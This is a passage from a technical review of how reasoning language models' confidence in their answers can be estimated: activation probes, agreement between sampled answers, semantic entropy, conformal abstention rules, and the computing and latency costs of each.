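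The trivia probe transferred well to simple sums but was close to chance on GSM8K, much like the 2022 predictor. Probes trained directly on mathematics do better, but less so when the model reasons for longer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, its success rate on three sets of mathematics questions rose from 87% to 92%, while the AUROC of a linear probe on the question fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This makes sense if success depends more on the reasoning itself at higher effort, since the probe makes its prediction before the reasoning starts. But a non-linear probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was present in a form the linear probe could not use. The non-linear probe failed on a related task, predicting the share of attempts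 that would succeed.

Reasoning doesn't always add to what a probe can detect. In the forecasting tests of *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of about 0.76 whether it was applied at the end of the question or late in the reasoning trace. The model's stated confidence ranked forecasts equally well but was less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe.

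### Turning a long trace into one number

A reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens, most of which carry little information about whether the answer is right. *Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026) describes how the usual ways of combining token probabilities into one score fail. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.99. Multiplying these gives a ten-token text a probability of 0.90, but a thousand-token trace only 0.00004, however good the reasoning. Averaging removes the penalty for length but hides low probabilities at the decisive steps. If one crucial token in the thousand has a probability of 0.3, the average falls only from 0.990 to 0.989.

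A token may have a low probability only because the model could have written either "so" or "therefore", and every token in a false premise can have a high probability. The average token probability is still somewhat useful in mathematics. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that the token probabilities of Qwen3-8B's whole response had an AUROC of 0.752 on contest problems.

Mao and colleagues compute an average token probability for each reasoning step, keep these averages in order, and search the sequence for patterns that separate right from wrong answers, such as confidence staying above some level between two points. The patterns typical of wrong answers were similar across four sets of reasoning questions, while those typical of right answers varied more. The best thresholds also differed from question to question, so the researchers needed a second network to set them.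 Simpler systems average token confidence over a sliding window and stop an attempt when that average drops.

### The RMCB benchmark

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest comparison of such methods, the Reasoning Model Confidence estimation Benchmark (RMCB). The benchmark contains 347,496 traces from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B. The researchers trained each estimator on 10,000 questions from ten datasets and tested it on about 52,000 questions from six others. Both groups of datasets covered mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning, so the estimators were not tested on unfamiliar fields.

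The researchers divided each trace into chunks at phrases that signal a change of direction, such as a self-correction. Most of their estimators combine the activations from these chunks, but two use a text encoder, a separate model that takes the words of the trace as input. The table gives averages over the six models and six test datasets for eight of the estimators:

| Estimator | Input | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
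|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own number | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.603 |
| Chunk-by-chunk probe | Activations, one chunk at a time | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.598 |
| Token statistics | Token probabilities in each chunk | 0.178 | 0.222 | 0.639 |
| Sequence network | Activations of all chunks in order | 0.165 | 0.222 | 0.653 |
| Simple graph network | The same, with links between successive chunks | 0.150 | 0.216 | 0.653 |
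| Dense graph network | The same, with many more links and details about each | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.656 |
| Text encoder | The words of the trace | 0.160 | 0.217 | 0.672 |
| Text encoder with structure | The words and their division into chunks | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.670 |

Even the best AUROC, 0.672, means that a right answer gets a higher confidence estimate than a wrong one only about two-thirds of the time. Stated confidence has a worse Brier score than a constant estimate of 0.5.

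Khanmohammadi and colleagues infer a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration because no method was best at both. Their table is weak evidence for this, since the text encoder with structure has the best ECE and an AUROC only 0.002 below the best, a gap much smaller than the variation between models.

Training for low ECE can nevertheless conflict with training for high AUROC. An estimator can lower its ECE by moving every estimate towards the average success rate, but this may blur the differences that AUROC measures. Early trials that optimised AUROC alone often produced very poor calibration. The researchers therefore selected estimators by a weighted score, 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE). A constant estimate equal to the true success rate would score 0.70, and the best results in the table score 0.74. To exclude near-constant estimators, the researchers also required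 each one to identify at least half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones.

More elaborate networks did little to improve the confidence estimates. The dense graph network describes each link between chunks with five features, yet it ranked answers no better than the sequence network and had a higher ECE. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that performance is limited by the information in the chunk activations, and that methods relying on them can't improve much further. A network can't recover information that was lost when a chunk was summarized. The success of the text encoder, which uses no activations, fits this explanation.

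### Whether the ceiling is real

The 4,096-token limit is one of several features of the benchmark that could have lowered the scores. Reasoning models often need more tokens than that on hard problems. An unfinished trace would probably count as wrong even if the model was on the right track, so some answers may have been labeled wrong because the model ran out of tokens.

A small model, GPT-5-nano, graded the open-ended answers, and its mistakes would pull AUROC towards 0.5. But they would have to be very frequent to explain these results. If it had graded one answer in ten wrongly at random, in a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an estimator with a true AUROC of 0.90 would still have scored 0.82. The benchmark leaves out methods that compare repeated answers because of the computation they require, so 0.672 could be a limit only for methods that use a single trace.

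Later probes did much better on two of the same models, so the models' small size does not explain the earlier results either. For Qwen3-8B, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trained a probe on the activations just before the final answer, using about 4,000 mathematics problems. On 580 attempts at problems from four mathematics contests, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. The best ECE from token probabilities, even after recalibration, was 0.270. The probe's advantage was smaller for a version of the model trained to state its confidence. It still had the highest AUROC (0.929, against 0.865 for the next best method), but recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143).

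Part of the difference from RMCB comes from how the scores were calculated. The contest figures pool two easier competitions with two harder ones, so a probe scores higher if it can tell an easy contest from a hard one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues computed AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results, so telling datasets apart does not raise the score.

The results of Xi and colleagues don't depend on pooling in this way. They trained a linear probe on 10,000 trivia questions, again with the activations just before the answer. For Qwen3-14B, the table compares it with stated confidence on two other sets of factual questions. The last row shows a second probe, trained on one multiple-choice test and applied to knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test that is also part of RMCB:

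| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.127 | 0.089 | 0.697 | 0.828 |

The limit near 0.67 that RMCB found therefore applies to its own design, which summarised activations by chunk and trained estimators on a broad mixture of questions, and not to activations in general. The later probes used activations from just before the answer and were trained on questions closer to the test questions. No experiment has yet separated the effects of these two changes.

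### What probes detect

A probe with a high AUROC across different questions can still be much worse at ranking answers to the same question. When Xi and colleagues measured AUROC among several answers to the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions couldn't raise it, it fell to 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking the most frequent answer. The probe therefore mostly detects whether the model has knowledge of a question's subject, which helps in deciding when to abstain but much less in choosing between candidate answers.

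The probe also tends to rate the model's misconceptions as likely to be correct. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, the probe's average estimate was 0.67.

In mathematics, much of what a probe detects is also visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested two Qwen3 models on hard problems. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided beforehand to count only a gain of at least 0.05 as evidence that the probe used information beyond the text, and both gains fell just short. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*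 (2026) similarly found that activations from early in the reasoning added little after controlling for question difficulty, though they still helped to separate two answers to the same question.

The case for activations is stronger for factual questions. Xi and colleagues built a comparable classifier from trace length, signs of hesitation, token probability and stated confidence. It worked well on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.858, but averaged only 0.697 on the three other factual tests.

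Subhnil and colleagues also found that a probe can be calibrated overall and still fail on most errors of a particular kind. They restarted the model from successive points in each wrong trace to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In some traces, after one step the model could no longer do so. For the larger model, the probe gave 81% of these traces at least a 50% chance of being right, compared with 47% of the traces where a fresh attempt could still have succeeded. Wrong traces were a minority, so these failures hardly affected the average calibration.

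### Transfer to new subjects

A probe may work less well on questions unlike those in its training set. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, using Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on nine sets of medical questions and five sets of questions about a passage. Their probes used activations from before the first token of the answer. Moving a probe to a different set on the same subject lowered its average AUROC from 0.624 to 0.558 for medical questions and from 0.759 to 0.709 for reading questions. Probes moved between medicine and reading did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.489.

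Training on several data sets helped. Probes trained on eight medical sets and tested on the ninth had an average AUROC of 0.627, which rose to 0.689 when the researchers kept only 250 of the 2,560 numbers in each activation. Choosing the 250 at random gave 0.678, so most of the gain came from using a smaller probe, which overfits the training data less.

One such peculiarity is answer length, if right answers in the training set tend to be shorter. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed this shortcut by adapting the true-or-false question from 2022. They added the word "True" or "False" to each model answer and trained a probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not rely on length or style. Probes trained this way on trivia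 beat conventional ones in five of six tests on new datasets. On Gemma-2-2B, AUROC on one new dataset rose from 0.654 to 0.745. But the conventional probes used activations from a different position in the text, which may account for some of the gain.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) attributes probes' failure to transfer between datasets to differences in the direction of the activation pattern for correct answers. The pattern was clear within each dataset, but on one dataset a transferred probe did worse than chance. Transfer again improved when probes were trained on several datasets together.

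How well probes generalize also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over a simple guess when applied to new datasets, while probes on Gemma and Qwen models lost all of theirs.

A probe that still ranks answers usefully on a new subject may give inaccurate probabilities there. Xi and colleagues' trivia probe ranked answers usefully on a set of mathematics problems, but its estimates no longer matched the share of answers that were right. A user needs checked answers from the new subject to tell whether about 80% of the answers given an estimate of 0.8 are right.

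## Confidence from agreement between repeated answers

A probe needs a model's activations and a set of checked answers to train on. Comparing several answers to the same question needs neither, so it also works with chatbots that return only text. In the simplest version, a system samples *K* answers, takes the most common one, *â*, and uses its share as the confidence estimate:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

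The sum counts the answers that match *â*, so six matches out of ten give a confidence of 0.6. The DeepSeek model that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would get 0.33, a useful warning that its answer may be wrong.

Xuezhi Wang and co-authors introduced this kind of voting in 2023 to raise accuracy, and called it self-consistency. The premise, as *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) summarises it, is that several lines of reasoning can lead to the one correct answer, while errors lead to different wrong answers. Other researchers then used the size of the majority as a confidence estimate.

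### Semantic entropy

Counting matching answers is easy for numbers and option letters but harder for sentences, because two sentences can differ in wording and mean the same. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar dealt with this in 2023 by grouping answers by meaning and measuring the spread over the groups, which they called semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kuhn, Gal and Jannik Kossen developed it into a method for detecting hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) sets out a common version:

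1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Use a small language model to judge, for each pair of answers, whether one entails the other, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Put two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. "It is in Cambridge" entails "It is in England" but not the reverse, so these two stay apart.
3. Divide the size of each group by the number of answers to get its share, *p*.
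4. Compute the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose ten answers, grouped by meaning, form groups of six, three and one. The entropy is then −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and at its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the four answers outside the largest group all had different meanings, the majority share would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

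The original definition, which *CoE* (2026) restates, weights each answer by its probability, so it requires token probabilities. Counting answers instead removes that requirement. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) points out that for multiple-choice questions, the grouping step is just sorting answers by letter.

Later studies found that the way answers are grouped considerably affects performance. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, varied how similar two answers had to be to share a group. Their version of the measure had an AUROC of 0.83 at the best setting. It fell to 0.72 when a strict setting split paraphrases into separate groups, and to 0.65 when a loose one merged contradictory answers.

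### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement between repeated answers shows how stable an answer is, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It found a handful of clear inconsistencies. It also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, an error that repeating the question may not expose.

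Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all mean the same as it. They tested how well several estimators separated right answers from errors of this kind, and then from errors that varied between samples. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions:

| Estimator | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
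|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.522 | 0.923 |
| Average token probability | 0.624 | 0.846 |
| P(True) | 0.684 | 0.802 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.792 | 0.927 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.847 | 0.948 |

Semantic entropy did poorly largely because the researchers selected errors on which all the samples agreed. Its AUROC was below 0.5 in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, because some right answers varied more than these errors did. The drop for the other estimators is more informative because it shows that repeated errors also look more like right answers in the token probabilities and activations. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors.

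Such errors are much more common on some questions than on others. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who drew 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Overall, 52% of its majority answers were wrong, so about seven in ten of its errors had at least 80% agreement. On 28% of the questions, every participant who tested the model got a wrong answer with high agreement.

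GPT-4.1 is an older model without a reasoning trace, and some GPQA questions may have faulty reference answers. A smaller check, with ten answers to each of 48 questions, found lower error rates in newer models. On questions where at least 80% of a model's answers agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time.

Models also repeat errors on facts they can recall in other circumstances. *HACK* (2025) found high certainty in 9% to 43% of such errors, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports 10% to 40%, using measures that include semantic entropy.

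More samples don't help if the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If it gives that answer with a probability of 0.9 each time, a thousand samples will only estimate that probability more precisely. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how much of the agreement on wrong answers such fixed probabilities explain. They measured how often a model gave each answer to a question in some runs, then simulated independent draws from those frequencies to predict the agreement in another run. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, the mathematics competition. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all of it.

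Some of these preferences are unrelated to an answer's content. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answers fell from 50% to 29%, and the model chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. The test was small, but shuffling the options each time the model answers is an easy precaution, because a preference for a position then shows up as disagreement between answers.

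Preference training, which teaches a model to favour responses that people rate higher, seems to make repeated answers more common. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero for these questions, so it can't rank them, while the spread of the token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.603. In a separate comparison, the share of single-group questions was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the chat version. Liu attributes this change to preference training because the share rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage in a different family of models. That increase is too small to show that preference training explains most of the change in Qwen.

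A second model can reveal some repeated errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%, which is why the second probe in the table helps. Ding found much more overlap on GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, whereas their general preferences for certain letters would have produced about five matches. Two models can more easily give the same answer when choosing from four options than when answering open questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence on multiple-choice tests.

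### Agreement in reasoning models

Reasoning makes a model's errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, showed this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so that nothing else about the model changes. Althoubi drew eight answers per question and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

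$$C = \sum_{a}\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is the number that give the wrong answer *a*. If five answers are wrong and four of them match, *C* is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6. With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter model's average *C* rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Average *C* rose for all ten combinations of model and question set. Many of the individual increases could be due to chance, but chance does not easily explain an increase in all ten.

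Agreement was slightly less informative with reasoning on. On the four sets other than that mathematics set, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one. But the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right also fell, from 37% to 14% on average. A user of the reasoning version would therefore see fewer wrong majorities, though disagreement would be a less reliable sign of them.

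Agreement was still the best single signal in this study, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89 for four reasoning models. The other signals included token probabilities, trace length, a probe and a count of hedging words. A combination of six signals, fitted on one set of mathematics problems, did no better than agreement alone on the other four sets.

Scores on multiple-choice tests need some care, because no estimator based on a model's output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, with accuracy *a* and a chance *c* of guessing right. It then knows a fraction *K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the answers, and the highest AUROC it can reach is

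$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the four-option GPQA questions right. By this formula, it answered 18% of the questions correctly without guessing, and the best possible AUROC was 0.735. Agreement's AUROC of 0.605 is therefore less poor than it looks.

### How many samples are enough

Althoubi did not test stated confidence, which turns out to be a strong competitor. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared it with agreement on 17 tasks, using three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. For more than one sample, they averaged the confidence stated with the majority answer. Their combined estimate is the plain average of this figure and the agreement share. The table gives average AUROCs:

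| Subjects | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 | Agreement, 2 | Agreement, 8 | Combined, 2 | Combined, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. This matters for reasoning models because every extra sample requires another full reasoning trace. Agreement does badly with two samples because it can take only two values, 0.5 and 1, which leaves most questions tied. Stated confidence breaks those ties. Stated confidence generally did better than agreement, but with eight samples agreement was clearly better on law questions (0.668 against 0.594) and on AIME, although the AIME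 set had only 60 problems.

A few samples often all agree even when the model's answers vary. A model that gives one answer 80% of the time will give it in all of three samples 51% of the time, but in all of ten samples only 11% of the time. Karimi and colleagues found that the AUROC of their entropy measure rose from 0.805 with four samples to 0.883 with ten, and then only to 0.887 with sixteen. Ten samples is therefore a reasonable number when agreement is used alone, and two or three may be enough when it is combined with stated confidence.

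### From a score to a rule for abstaining

A system needs a cut-off to decide whether an entropy of 0.90 is low enough to answer. Conformal methods set one using calibration questions with known answers. For example, if a model answered 99 calibration questions correctly, the cut-off could be the 90th-lowest of their uncertainty scores. If the model correctly answers a new question from the same source, that question's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the cut-off, regardless of how the model works or how the scores are distributed.

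The method of Karimi and colleagues, adaptive conformal semantic entropy, applies this to ten sampled answers. It scales their semantic entropy to a score *u* between 0 and 1, then raises the score if the groups look fragile, for example because the answers in the largest group are only loosely similar. The adjusted score is

$$\hat{u} = \frac{\lambda u}{1 + (\lambda - 1)u}$$

where λ runs from 1 for solid groups to 2 for the most fragile. In the researchers' example, a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Sydney nine times and Canberra once. The score is 0.55, just under a cut-off of 0.58, so the system would answer Sydney. The adjustment raises the score to 0.62, and the system abstains. But if all ten answers were Sydney, *u* would be 0, and the formula gives 0 for any λ. The system would always accept a unanimous error.

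The guarantee is also narrower than it may sound. Karimi and colleagues describe it as a limit on the error rate among accepted answers, but their theorem covers something else:

$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{the answer is right}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With α at 10%, the system accepts at least 90% of the right answers, but it may accept any number of wrong ones. If a model gave ten identical answers to every question and was right on 10% of the questions, every score would be 0. The system would accept everything, satisfy the theorem and be wrong 90% of the time. To limit errors among accepted answers, a developer must also use the wrong calibration answers to set the cut-off.

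In the tests, the error rate among accepted answers was 4.4%, 8.8% and 17.8% for α of 5%, 10% and 20%, always below α. These figures are hard to interpret because the reported share of accepted answers rises from 55.4% to 89.4% as α increases. A larger α lowers the cut-off, so one rule applied to the same answers should accept fewer of them and can't accept more.

The same approach can return a set of answers instead of abstaining. Each sampled answer gets a score, and the set contains those that score below a cut-off. The cut-off is chosen so that a right answer among the samples has at least a 90% chance of being included. At this setting (α = 10%), the sets contained 1.07 answers on average. The set can't contain the right answer if none of the ten samples is right.

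Both guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the new question could have swapped places with any calibration question without changing the statistics. Calibrating a system on trivia and then using it for medical questions violates this assumption. If right answers vary more in medicine, the system will reject more of them than α allows. If the model repeats more of its errors there, the system will accept more wrong answers. The scores won't reveal either change. Karimi and colleagues drew their calibration and test questions from the same datasets, so their results don't show how large the effect would be.

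A change of model can cause the same problem. A combination of signals that Althoubi fitted on Gemma models still ranked answers well on Olmo models, with an AUROC of 0.837. But its expected calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a combination fitted on Olmo itself. A cut-off therefore needs new calibration questions whenever the subject or the model changes.

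## How much time and computing each estimator adds

The estimators described so far differ more in the time and computing they add than in accuracy. Stating a confidence takes about ten extra tokens, while measuring agreement between ten answers takes nine extra reasoning traces. The provider pays for the extra computing, and the user experiences the added latency, the time spent waiting for a response. A method can add a lot of computing but little latency, or the reverse.

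### A simple cost model

A language model reads a prompt quickly because the hardware can process all its tokens at once. It writes slowly because each token depends on the ones before it. Engineers therefore time the two stages separately. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) lists the usual measures, which include the time to the first token (mostly reading) and the time per output token (writing). A rough estimate of latency is

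$$T \approx \frac{n_{\text{read}}}{v_{\text{read}}} + \frac{n_{\text{write}}}{v_{\text{write}}}$$

where *n* is a number of tokens and *v* a speed in tokens per second.

Suppose a server reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 100. It reads a 200-token question in 0.02 seconds and then takes 80 seconds to write an 8,000-token reasoning trace. If the model then writes ten more tokens to state its confidence, that adds 0.1 seconds. The server doesn't have to read the trace again because it keeps its intermediate results for text it has already processed.

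Asking for a confidence estimate in a new session, as Mei and colleagues did for self-inspection, requires the model to read the trace again. In the example this takes 0.8 seconds. Reading the trace involves about as much arithmetic as writing it did, but is faster because the hardware does the work in parallel. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports timings for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Writing a response took 12.79 seconds on average, and 20 extra passes with slightly altered inputs took 0.90 seconds in total, so one pass took about 1/280 of the writing time. This speed advantage disappears if a reasoning model writes a second long trace while checking the first.

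Ten samples averaging 8,000 tokens each take 800 seconds to generate one after another at 100 tokens per second. If the server generates them in parallel, the user waits only for the longest. If that sample has 12,000 tokens, the wait is 120 seconds, 40 more than for a single average sample, but the server still does ten times as much computing.

Parallel samples also use capacity that could serve other users. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* reports a 24-hour test in which a server handled ten simultaneous requests. The server generated about 109 tokens a second in total, and 11 to 15 a second for each request. Ten samples for one user would have filled all ten request slots.

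The table applies the same assumptions to the main estimators. Extra tokens and extra waiting are relative to a single 8,000-token trace.

| Estimator | Extra tokens written | Extra waiting | Access needed | When the estimate arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated before answering | About 10 | 0.1 s | Text | Before the trace |
| Probe on the question | 0 | Under 0.01 s | Activations | Before the trace |
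| Probe at the end of the trace | 0 | Under 0.01 s | Activations | Just before the answer |
| Average token probability | 0 | Under 0.01 s | Token probabilities | With the answer |
| Confidence stated with the answer | About 10 | 0.1 s | Text | With the answer |
| P(True) in a new session | 1 | 0.8 s | Token probabilities | After the answer |
| Two samples in parallel | 8,000 | Up to 40 s | Text | After the slower trace |
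| Ten samples in parallel | 72,000 | 40 s | Text | After the slowest trace |
| Ten samples in sequence | 72,000 | 720 s | Text | After the last trace |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples in parallel | 72,000 | About 41 s | Text | After the answers have been grouped |

Probes add almost no computation because the model already computes the activations they use. An 8-billion-parameter model does roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and a linear probe on 4,096 activations adds about 8,000.

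*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) points out that if a service returns only text, a small model on the user's own hardware can supply the activations for a probe. Generating the original answer still accounts for most of the wait. The paper also notes that some services charge extra for repeated sampling, while others charge for the shared prompt only once. Paying for the prompt only once saves very little when the question is short and the trace is long.

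An estimate made before the trace can save all 80 seconds, for example by sending a question the model is unlikely to answer correctly straight to a search tool. An estimate made afterwards can only affect what the system does with the answer. If the estimate is meant to inform a reader, the system can show the answer first and add the confidence a moment later, as *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* suggests. If the system withholds doubtful answers, users always have to wait for the estimate.

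### Measured overheads

The most widely quoted figure is that semantic entropy needs 5 to 10 times as much computing as ordinary use of a model. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes this range from the number of answers that such methods usually sample, and Sakai and colleagues repeat it in 2026. Because the range counts answers instead of measuring time, it leaves out the work of grouping them by meaning. The procedure described in *Semantic Entropy Probes* compares each new answer with a member of each existing group, so ten answers that all agree need nine comparisons, and ten that all differ need 45.

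Karimi and colleagues timed their own entropy method on trivia questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a consumer graphics card. One ordinary answer took 0.86 seconds. The entropy method took 5.47 seconds, or 6.4 times as long, with 4.21 seconds spent sampling ten answers and 1.26 seconds grouping and scoring them. Sampling ten answers took only about five times as long as producing one, presumably because the card generated several at once. Peak memory rose from 9.3 to 12.3 gigabytes.

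Grouping took 23% of the time here because the answers were short, and its share would be much smaller for a reasoning model. If each answer followed an 80-second trace and the system compared only the final answers, the 1.26 seconds spent on grouping would be a negligible part of the total. The researchers also ran 1,200 calibration questions once per dataset, which at 5.47 seconds each comes to just under two hours.

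The extra resources needed to estimate confidence after answering depend heavily on the baseline. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027), a July 2026 paper for a 2027 conference, reports that stating confidence after answering takes 2.3 to 2.5 times the resources of an estimate from the question alone. Applying a probe after the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times the resources of the same baseline. Both after-answer figures include the resources used to write the answer.

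These ratios don't hold for long reasoning. In the worked example, stating a confidence before answering takes about 0.12 seconds, while answering and then stating a confidence takes just over 80 seconds, more than 600 times as long. That difference matters only if the system might decide not to answer. A user who wants the answer anyway has to wait for it in either case, and the confidence estimate then adds only about 0.1% to the time.

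*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured slowdown. Its method runs the same input through a model ten times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. It treats variation between the runs as uncertainty and uses it to reduce the influence of words whose internal representation is unstable. On an Nvidia A100 processor, a batch of 32 inputs of 128 tokens took 62.9 milliseconds normally and 1,426.9 with the method, or 22.7 times as long. The ten passes run one after another, and each took on average more than twice as long as a normal pass.

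The models in this test were classifiers from the BERT family, which read a text and choose a label but do not write text or reasoning traces. The full method took about 45 milliseconds per input, less time than the server in the worked example takes to write five tokens. Multiplying the time by 22.7 on a very short task can therefore be easier to tolerate than doubling it on a long one.

The extra computing also improved calibration only slightly. Averaged over three tasks, ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.096. A temperature adjustment alone lowered it to 0.037 and took less than a millisecond, while combining the two gave 0.038. Hossain and colleagues present their method as a complement to temperature adjustment, with some benefits on unfamiliar data, but these results give little reason to use it when calibration is the only goal.

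### Moving the cost into training

A developer can run a compute-heavy confidence estimator once, on a set of training questions, and train a small predictor to reproduce its estimates. The predictor can then estimate confidence on users' questions without the model generating extra answers. Three methods do this, each with a different training target.

Semantic entropy probes learn from the spread of a model's own answers. For each training question, Kossen and colleagues stored the activations from one ordinary answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into high and low groups, choosing the threshold that made each group as uniform as possible, and trained a linear classifier to predict the group from the activations. When a user asks a question, the classifier needs the activations at only one position, either the end of the question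 or the end of the answer.

This training needs no correct answers, so developers can use unlabelled questions. But the probe learns to predict disagreement between sampled answers rather than error, so, like semantic entropy, it is poor at detecting mistakes the model repeats.

Semantic self-distillation predicts the spread of answers in more detail. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions and used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Answers with similar meanings have similar lists. A small network then learned to predict from the activations at the end of the question how the answers would be distributed. Its output is a probability density *q*, which is high for meanings that the model is likely to express. The uncertainty score is

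$$H_2 = -\log \int q(z \mid h)^2 \, dz$$

where *h* stands for the activations and *z* for a possible meaning. The integral is large when the density concentrates around a few meanings, so a concentrated prediction gives a low score. For the type of density used here, a mixture of bell curves, the integral has an exact formula and requires no sampling.

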